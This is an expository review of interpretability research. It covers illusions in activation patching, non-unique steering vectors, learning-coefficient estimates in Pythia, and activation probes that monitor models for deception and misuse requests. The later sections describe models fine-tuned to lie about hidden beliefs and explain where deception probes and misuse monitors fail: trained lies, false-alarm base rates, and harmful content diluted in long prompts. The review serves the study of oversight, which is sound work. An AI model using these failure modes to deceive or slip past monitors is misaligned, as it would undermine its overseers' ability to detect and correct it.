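Suppose the original input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit, changes the original activation to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch uses variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit. Judged by the output alone, v appears to be the direction that represents the input.

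Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John giving something to an unnamed person, the model predicts "Mary" next. Earlier circuit research had found that one MLP layer contributed little to this prediction. Makelov and colleagues searched that layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces a desired output when patched. Patching along the direction it found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not influence the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. If the direction had carried the information in the ordinary way, removing that part should have made little difference.

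In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives the objection some force, because one can rotate its hidden units so that v becomes the unit that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but noted that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components.

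### Why larger effects are not better evidence

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general account of such cases. If Δ is the difference between two activations and w is the gradient of the output, replacing the whole activation changes the output by about w·Δ. If Δ is split into perpendicular parts, their effects add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output in the opposite direction.

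In the toy network, replacing the whole activation raises the output by 4. Patching along v also raises it by 4, so the remainder contributes nothing, even though it includes the only unit that carries the signal. Other directions have larger effects. Patching along roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) raises the output by 8.3, and the remainder would lower it by 4.3. A search that rewards larger effects will select this direction over v, and a researcher who treats effect size as evidence will trust it most.

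The same thing happens in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on the sentiment of film reviews, using the last activation before the output. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the activation only along the learned direction had 3.0 times the effect of replacing all of it, and across six small models the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They then trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, rather than to produce the largest possible effect. The resulting effect came close to that target across fourteen models, so most of the excess came from the original training objective.

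These results concern patching, whereas steering adds a vector. The exact illusion of Makelov and colleagues does not apply to steering, but a simpler one does, since adding 2 to the dormant unit raises the toy network's output by 4. The risk depends on how the researcher finds the vector. The difference of means between inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), which does not change the dormant unit because that unit never varies. A vector trained to change the output could change the dormant unit as well.

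Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this risk by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. On a task about gender, when one kind of pathway was present, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. The experiment shows that an optimised search will exploit such pathways where they exist, but it does not measure how common they are in ordinary models.

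Hidden pathways would also make steering harder to test. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example in which an intervention does nothing in one context but changes the output in another. So a steering vector that shows no side effects on one set of prompts may still cause them on others.

### Different vectors with similar effects

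If many different vectors steer equally well, success cannot single out one of them as the model's own representation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. For weak steering, the output scores are approximately

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the output without steering and the matrix J describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any such v₀ gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

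It is less certain whether real models have many such directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B vary appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But a direction along which activations seldom vary can still affect the output, as the dormant unit does, and they acknowledge not verifying the connection. J also differs between prompts, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

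They also extracted two steering vectors for each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, one by difference of means and the other by principal component analysis. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet classifiers gave the steered texts similar trait scores. This is suggestive, but two vectors that hardly affected the trait would also produce similar scores. The full outputs, however, were not equivalent. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to the steering vector in Qwen2.5-3B shifted the output scores by 85–105% as much as the original steering had.

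Other work supports the weaker claim that quite different vectors can produce similar scores on a trait. Braun and colleagues tested seven types of prompt, which often gave vectors with different directions, and no type clearly outperformed the rest. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several independent directions that each influence whether a model refuses a request.

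### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts correspond to a curve in a model's activation space rather than to a single direction. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The months also formed a loop, while letters and ages lay along open curves.

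A straight line between two points on a loop cuts across the middle. If the days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the activation halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre and 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday. Halfway along the arc through Tuesday and Wednesday, it would be 0.45 from each of them. The straight path therefore gives later layers an input unlike any they normally receive.

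Manifold steering follows the curve instead. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations, moved along it in 50 steps, and replaced the model's activation with the point on the curve at each step. The predicted day changed in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. With straight-line steering, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. The table shows how much the outputs differed, over the whole path, from the model's outputs without intervention.

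| Concept | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths were closer to the fitted curves than straight lines were, though the match was much looser for ages than for the other concepts. This is better evidence about representation than successful steering in one direction, because the curve predicts a series of intermediate outputs.

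*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure with probability distributions. The researchers steered a model from predicting numbers centred on 300 toward numbers centred on 700. Steering along a straight line made the predictions much too spread out by the time their centre reached 500, while following the curve kept the spread about right. In artificial data, *Curveball Steering* outperformed straight-line steering when the curvature was high, and the difference grew with steering strength.

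Both of Wurgaft and colleagues' methods start and end at the same activations, so the curve helps mainly at the points in between. Their concepts also have a known order, so the researcher knows where each average belongs. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to learn the curved surface from unlabeled data, but it is still unclear whether concepts such as honesty have a comparable shape. A loop also fits within a flat subspace of two or more dimensions, so these findings are stronger evidence against the idea that each concept has a single direction than against the broader idea that concepts occupy linear subspaces.

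### Control without an explanation

Defenders of steering can accept much of this, because a vector can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Venkatesh and Kurapath themselves call the limitation "representational, not functional". This is a reasonable defence of steering as a tool, but people who rely on it can no longer claim that steering makes a model transparent. They also have to compare steering with prompting on performance.

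Steering saves little computation compared with prompting. In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, who also co-led the work on AxBench, calculates that a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once the context is a few thousand tokens long. Wu sees a stronger case for steering when a developer wants to suppress a concept and users may try to get around the restriction. Vectors trained with RePS resisted jailbreak prompts that defeated written instructions.

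Better methods also narrow the gap in performance. Before steering, researchers can check how consistent the differences between their paired examples are, which should help them avoid concepts that no single vector can steer. Training the vector helps more, and in AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. But training that rewards a change in the output also leads DAS to inflated effects and hidden pathways, so the vectors that give the most control may be the least reliable evidence of how the model works.

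Makelov and colleagues found stronger evidence about representation when they repeated their search in GPT-2's residual stream. Patching along the new direction reversed the model's preference between the two names, even after they removed the part of the direction that could have little effect. They also derived a direction without optimising for the output. Earlier circuit research had identified the attention heads that read the signal, so the team calculated which change to the residual stream would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other. Patching along that direction also reversed the preference. Researchers can't yet use this second method for a concept such as honesty, because nobody knows which heads to examine.

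## Does the learning coefficient track real mechanisms?

Most of the evidence for the LLC comes from small models, in which researchers matched changes in the estimate to changes they had found by other means. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made a stricter comparison in a language model with a billion parameters. They used interventions to identify the components that perform a task, then checked whether the geometry of the loss picks out the same components at the same points in training. If a component contributes more to the task, removing it or slightly changing its weights should damage the predictions more, so the two measurements should rise and fall together.

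### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The model was Pythia-1B, which has 154 public checkpoints. Each of its 16 layers contains eight attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 components. The task used strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", with four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. Wherever a closing bracket came next, the model had to predict its type. Ji and colleagues chose this task because the correct algorithm is known. It keeps a list of the open brackets, called a stack, and always closes the most recent one.

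Pythia-1B is only moderately good at this. By the end of training, its top prediction was right 59.5% of the time. In most of its mistakes, it predicted an opening bracket, which is usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, the researchers removed components one at a time, then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to assign roles. They identified 26 components that work in five stages: encoding the current token, updating the stack, reading which type of bracket is due, turning that into a prediction, and adjusting the final output. When they deleted the stack information from the components that update it, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random information of the same dimension left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence, independent of the LLC, that the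 circuit is real.

### Fisher information

Ji and colleagues measured damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Let K(u) be the average divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after a small change u to one component's weights. Then

K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how steeply the divergence rises in each direction, which is to say its curvature.

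For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the first a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−w). The Fisher information for w is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, so raising w by 0.2 causes a divergence of about ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005. At p = 0.99 the same change causes a divergence of only 0.0002. A general rise in the model's confidence can therefore lower the Fisher information of many components, regardless of what each one does.

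The trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries, summarises a component's sensitivity. If the weights change randomly by an amount r, the average divergence is about half the trace times r².

In theory the LLC contains information that F lacks, because it also reflects directions like the earlier u⁴ example, where the curvature at the minimum is zero. But the estimator works with perturbations of finite size. If the loss is exactly quadratic, with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the estimate is

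λ̂ = ½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ)

The number s grows with two of the sampler's settings, the inverse temperature and how far the sampler may move. The table shows how much each of three directions contributes to the estimate at different values of s.

| s | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.750 |
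| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.495 |

At small s, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. At large s, it approaches half the number of directions that affect the predictions at all, which is the correct LLC for a regular model.

### Strong agreement on brackets, weak agreement on text

At the final checkpoint, the estimated LLC of the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with their importance under ablation (0.51 among the attention heads and 0.80 among the MLPs). However, Ji and colleagues used a small value of s, and the estimate ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (rank correlation 0.997). The result therefore supports a link between curvature and causal importance, but it is not evidence that singular learning theory adds anything beyond curvature.

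On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. This comparison is less reliable because it used only 177 closing brackets instead of 5,493, and nobody has established that the same circuit operates on natural text. The correlations also depended on how the perturbations were scaled. The main analysis scaled each perturbation to the typical size of the weights it changed. When all perturbations had the same absolute size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true LLC does not depend on this scaling, so the change is another sign that the estimates reflect something other than the true LLC.

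Monitoring depends more on whether the measurements change together during training. Ji and colleagues correlated changes in each component's geometry between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablating that component, and with changes in the typical ablation effect across the whole model. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives median correlations, with the last two measures also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

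| Measure | Own ablation effect | Model-wide ablation effect | Own effect, circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| LLC estimate at large s (quadratic part) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The correlation of 0.51 held up well, with positive values for 97% of the components and similar results on a second set of strings. But a component's Fisher trace tracked the model-wide trend almost as well as it tracked the component's own importance. Someone watching the trace could tell that components were becoming more important but would learn much less about which ones.

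At large s, where the estimate comes closest to the theoretical LLC, it was more specific to each component but hardly followed the growth of the bracket circuit. Ji and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose a component adds aθ to an output with normally distributed noise of variance one, and the trained value of θ is 1. Then K = ½a²(θ − 1)², so the LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero a. Removing the component causes a divergence of a²/2, which is 0.5 when a = 1 and 50 when a = 10. The component becomes a hundred times as important while its LLC stays the same, because the LLC measures how many directions are constrained, not how strongly. If most circuits grow in this way, the LLC will detect a new constraint when it appears but miss much of the circuit's later growth.

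The third measure in the table, the Fisher information for a single number that multiplies the component's whole output, did best. This is unsurprising because changing that number slightly is close to a very small ablation. Once the researchers adjusted for this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation.

A component's geometry can also change when the component does not. Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks from pairs of checkpoints to find out where changes in a component's Fisher trace came from. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, later parts of the network for 44%, and earlier parts for 35%. The trace rose late in training because the earlier parts changed.

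Redundancy is a problem here too, because the eight first-layer attention heads can stand in for one another. Removing all of them does far more damage than the individual ablations suggest. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their individual ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03).

### When the sampler moves too far

Estimating the LLC requires SGLD to stay near the trained weights. To check whether it does, Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the model's predictions, loss and accuracy hardly change. They tested five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, with two runs each. With the standard settings of a software library for LLC estimation, none of the 48 runs ended inside the region. At the smaller of two step sizes, the weights typically moved by about three times their own size.

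Many of the estimates were also negative, because the sampler found weights that did better on brackets than the checkpoint did. A stronger spring would hold the sampler in place, but keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size would have required one about 7,000 times as strong as the standard spring. At that strength, the loss hardly influences the samples, so the sampler simply explores a ball around the weights.

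In an earlier sweep with a much weaker spring, the average loss of the whole model rose from 1.4 to 10.6. A model that gave every token in Pythia's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the sampler was mostly visiting broken networks. Even so, the LLC curves for individual components rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, though this association disappeared when the researchers compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints (a correlation of 0.02). An LLC curve can therefore look meaningful even when the samples behind it are far from the trained weights.

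When the samples were confined to the region, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. With perturbations of 10% of the typical weight size, the average divergence differed from the Fisher approximation by well under 1%. The extra information the LLC contains in theory was therefore barely measurable at this scale.

The estimates are also sensitive to temperature. In principle the inverse temperature should cancel out, but in Pythia-1B the quadratic estimate grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in s and had not levelled off at the largest value in the main analysis. This is because the model has directions of nearly every steepness, and the estimate always counts more of them as s increases. There is therefore no obvious value of s to choose for the estimate.

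Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, examines another difficulty, which affects any checkpoint in the middle of training. Such a checkpoint need not be a minimum, so the loss may simply slope downhill. If the loss changes by g per unit of distance and has no curvature, the standard estimate is

−t²h²g²

where t is the inverse-temperature scale and h is the width of the region that the spring allows. With t = 100, h = 0.01 and g = 1, the estimate is −1, an impossible value for the true coefficient.

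An alternative measure, the variance of the sampled losses, does not require a reference loss. But each loss is normally computed on a small random batch of data, which adds variance. Cai estimates that this batch noise made up 77.5% of the total variance in a small image classifier at epoch 40. After correcting for it, Cai found that the measure fell and then rose again in all five training runs. The uncorrected measure kept falling over the second half of training, which would have given a wrong account of how these networks developed.

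### Checks against known answers

Lau and colleagues found good agreement with the known learning coefficients for deep linear networks, but the formula they used gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound for any particular solution. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) generated solutions whose exact coefficients they knew, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and tested five samplers on them.

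Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. The most reliable sampler was a version of SGLD that adapts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradient (RMSProp preconditioning). It was accurate over a wider range of settings and better at ranking networks, and a correct ranking is enough for many uses. Its failures were also easier to notice. On a small language model, it returned an error value when the steps were too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

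These results answer part of the criticism from Ji and colleagues, whose 48 runs used plain SGLD. But nobody has proved that any of these samplers should work. The usual convergence theorems assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption already fails for two layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the samplers' success an open theoretical problem. Success on deep linear networks may also not carry over to transformers.

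### Complexity and compression

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, but it should predict how well the model compresses. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested this by quantization, which means rounding each parameter to one of a limited number of values. If the allowed values are a distance h apart, each of the d parameters can move within an interval of that width, and together they fill a volume of about h^d. Rounding is safe if this volume fits inside the volume of good solutions, which is about ε^λ for a loss tolerance ε. Setting the two equal gives

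bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

A model with a higher LLC should therefore need finer rounding.

The researchers used Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values they could round the weights to while keeping the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC (R² of about 0.98). This is the best evidence so far that the estimates are meaningful in large transformers, because rounding weights does not involve SGLD.

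This evidence has weaknesses, however. The researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits. The LLC and the number of values also both rise steadily during training, so each would correlate with almost anything else that does. Plotting the number of values against the training step gave similar curves. The formula is for bits, which are the logarithm of the number of values, but the straight-line fits use the number itself. Other forms of compression gave less consistent results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but for the largest model the relationship flattened late in training.

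The estimates were also implausibly small, in the hundreds for every model. In a model with a billion parameters, an LLC of 500 would mean that halving the loss tolerance requires only 0.0000005 more bits per parameter, compared with half a bit in a regular model. Urdshals and colleagues accept that such values are unrealistic. They also could not use the inverse temperature the theory recommends, because it made the estimates unstable. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, and assume the errors stay roughly constant. The compression results are consistent with that assumption but do not test it directly.

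### Objections to the theory

Better samplers would not settle whether Bayesian learning is a good model of training. Kosoy listed the lack of an extension to SGD, or to some other practical algorithm, as one of two gaps in the theory. Urdshals and colleagues agree that the theory explains transitions only for Bayesian learners and that the evidence for SGD is empirical. They cite a toy model of superposition in which the loss fell and the LLC rose both when a Bayesian learner received more data and when SGD took more steps.

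A more modest reply is that the LLC describes the loss landscape around a set of weights, however the network arrived there, so it can be a useful measurement even if SGD is nothing like Bayesian learning. This is a good defence of using the LLC to describe a network, but it does not support claims about which solution training will reach, and the hope of steering training toward safe solutions depends on such claims. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, in which training shifted toward the rule whose relative LLC had fallen, supports those claims indirectly.

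Another problem is that the theory's main results describe what happens as the loss tolerance goes to zero or the amount of data goes to infinity, and real networks may be far from both limits. The estimates from Pythia-1B never level off, which suggests that this matters in practice. Urdshals and colleagues also use theorems that assume independent examples. They can treat each block of pretraining text as one example, but they say that their framework does not yet explain abilities that models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where much of safety training takes place.

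Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that even if learners favour solutions with a low coefficient, this cannot explain why neural networks generalise well unless the theory also establishes which functions have low coefficients. Kosoy also pointed out a similar gap, that the theory applies to any singular model, good or bad, and does not identify what is special about the architectures that work.

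Urdshals and colleagues prove that one can encode data so that a function gets a shorter description if it takes up more of the parameter space, and that the LLC determines the length of that description. The LLC therefore measures a kind of simplicity, though the random table of Lau and colleagues suggests it may not be what people mean by simple. The theory does not yet predict whether an honest policy or a deceptive one that performs equally well in training would have the lower LLC in a large model.

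### From detection to prediction

To use the LLC as a warning system, developers would need it to change before a dangerous ability appears, or at least soon enough for them to act. Barez and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the evidence so far is largely retrospective. Researchers have detected transitions after training and matched them to events they already knew about, but Barez and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated that they can predict a transition before it occurs. Ji and colleagues' comparison does not change this, since they also analysed saved checkpoints of a finished model.

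Theory suggests that transitions will be hard to predict from the LLC, which describes only the solution a network currently occupies. In the free-energy account, the timing of a transition also depends on the loss and complexity of the solution the network will move to, and the LLC estimate contains no information about either. A warning would have to come from structure that forms gradually before it affects behaviour.

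Some structure does form in that way. Barez and colleagues describe language models whose circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the models' factual knowledge improved. They also describe researchers who forecast abilities by other means. The researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how this shifted the point at which the ability appeared. They could then use the shift to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

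A convincing test of the LLC would need new training runs. Before each run, the researchers would fix the sampler, its settings and a rule for raising an alarm. During the run, they would estimate the LLC using only the checkpoints available so far. For each alarm, they would name an ability, a group of components and a period within which the ability should appear. Another team would test for the ability without knowing about the alarms.

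The test would also need runs in which the ability never appears, because otherwise any measure that rises throughout training would seem to predict the ability every time. Wang and Murfet have shown one way to produce such runs. When they removed the relevant tokens from the loss, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Finally, the LLC would have to give earlier or more accurate warnings than signals that take less compute, including the training step, the loss curve, the Fisher trace and ordinary tests of each checkpoint. A single LLC estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end Nvidia processor, and a warning system would need many estimates during every run.

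## Monitoring and auditing models through their activations

Developers already use activations to monitor finished models while they run, although nobody has yet shown that the LLC can warn of a dangerous ability before it appears. A probe can score every token a model reads or writes, and a high score can trigger a refusal or a closer check. Developers can also read activations before release to find out why a model behaves well in tests. Monitoring has a weaker requirement than steering, because the direction only has to stay correlated with the behaviour of interest. The main danger is that the correlation fails on inputs unlike the probe's training examples.

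### Probes for deception

Much of the work on deception probes builds on a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Its researchers gave a model short factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. They then tested the probe in situations where the model deceived someone, for example about insider trading, without being directly told to lie. They scored each response by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. They set the threshold for flagging a response so that 1% of ordinary responses would exceed it, and reported that the probe then flagged at least 96% of deceptive responses.

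In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study. They could match the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. This can greatly understate how many honest responses are flagged. Suppose 95 honest responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and five have ten tokens each, all scoring 1. Flagging every score above 0 would flag about 0.5% of the tokens but 5% of the responses. With the threshold corrected, detection on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

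Cooney and colleagues then tried the same design on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that each model answered correctly under neutral instructions, then repeated the questions with prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo probe had a median of 0.84 and tended to work better on more capable models.

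Lies learned in training are a harder test. The researchers fine-tuned 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it. One model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. The table shows balanced accuracy for four detectors. The follow-up probe reads activations while the model answers "did you lie?", and the third detector uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions.

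| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model that reads the written reasoning | At least 0.95 | 0.82 |

If the Apollo probe's false-positive rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it caught only about 5% of the lies. Its scores still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, so the activations contained some of the relevant information. However, the threshold no longer suited the data. The language model did best partly because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by discarding responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of them, which favours any detector that reads the reasoning.

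The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers prompted a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, instead of training it to, the Apollo probe still scored 0.50, while the follow-up probe scored 0.85. The Apollo probe therefore does not work on this kind of lie at all, whereas fine-tuning seems to weaken the follow-up probe.

Errors in the test data can make a probe look better or worse than it is. A model that has learned to say something false is not lying if it has come to believe the statement or repeats it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues found that an earlier model, which other researchers had trained to treat every user as a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. They also ran an automated check on part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark on which earlier detectors had often done little better than chance. The check disagreed with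 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers, so some of the poor results may reflect bad labels.

### Deception and its correlates

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find a lot of information in model activations, but Barez and colleagues still urge caution about what its presence proves. A deception probe may respond to a topic, tone or instruction that happened to accompany the lies in its training data. For example, an early lie detector by Zou and colleagues also responded when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying.

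Lies also differ in what they are about and why the model tells them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on four kinds of lies from the benchmark. In one, the model tries to convince a user of a false claim about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it hides what it knows about the user. The other two put the model in a harmful context, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, and test whether it gives an answer it knows is wrong or misreports what it knows.

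A probe that works on one kind of lie may not work on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of true and false statements. A probe trained on any one type worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and in conversations where the user expected false statements. These probes may therefore have relied partly on whether a statement was what the user expected. A probe trained on all the types together did about as well on each type as the best specialised probe.

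This suggests training probes on more varied examples. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that a model can represent different types of deception differently, although some types overlap heavily. But when Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on more varied data, its median accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on a closely related one, so more variety alone does not reliably improve a probe.

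Role-play is especially hard to classify. A model that plays a liar produces false statements, but nobody is deceived if the user asked for the performance. The model may also adopt the character's beliefs, in which case it isn't lying by the usual definition. Researchers often use role-play to produce training examples, so a probe can easily learn to detect fiction or acting instead of deception. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a related problem in a section on the "internal conflation of roleplay with deception".

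Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. On the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many and can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically. On the strong hope, it would support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. They also point out that validating a detector is circular. Researchers need examples of lies to test it, but to show that a model is lying they must already have some way of detecting what it believes. The lies that are hardest to detect are therefore likely to be missing from the test.

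### Why a 1% false-positive rate can be too high

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it can make a monitor almost useless if the behaviour is rare. Let p be the share of responses that are deceptive, d the share of those that the probe detects, and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model gives a million responses a day and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe with a detection rate of 73.2% catches about 73 of these. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest responses, so fewer than 1% of the responses it flags are deceptive.

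| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 73.2% | 0.1% | 73 | 1,000 | 6.8% |
| 73.2% | 0.01% | 73 | 100 | 42% |

Cutting false positives helps much more than perfect detection, which would make little difference. Nobody knows how often deployed models deceive people, so the figure of 100 is only an illustration. A probe that is impractical as a monitor can still be useful in an audit designed to provoke lies, where deception might be more common. If one response in a hundred were deceptive, 43% of the alarms in the first row would be genuine.

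False alarms become more likely in long sessions. If an AI agent takes 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of harmless sessions will trigger at least one. Developers therefore need to know whether a reported false-alarm rate applies to tokens, responses or whole sessions. They also need to know what kind of harmless text the researchers used to measure it.

### Probes that screen for misuse

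Developers have made the most progress with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. These requests are easier to detect than deception because people can usually judge from the text whether a request is harmful, which makes the training labels more reliable.

Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses two stages to deal with the base-rate problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every exchange as it happens, using Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at every layer. If the score is high, a separate language model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because it responds to each one with a second check rather than immediately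 refusing the request.

The researchers ran this system on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, so the researchers also paid people to try to defeat it. These testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, but no single approach that worked on all eight target questions. Probes can still fail under adversarial pressure.

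Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid because legitimate security work involves many of the same questions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that prompt length was the main obstacle. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still −0.999. In their tests, this probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

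Taking the single highest score avoids the dilution but gives a long prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm. One design of this type flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The probe selected for further tests is a compromise that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted to look for attacks.

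| Error | Simple average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
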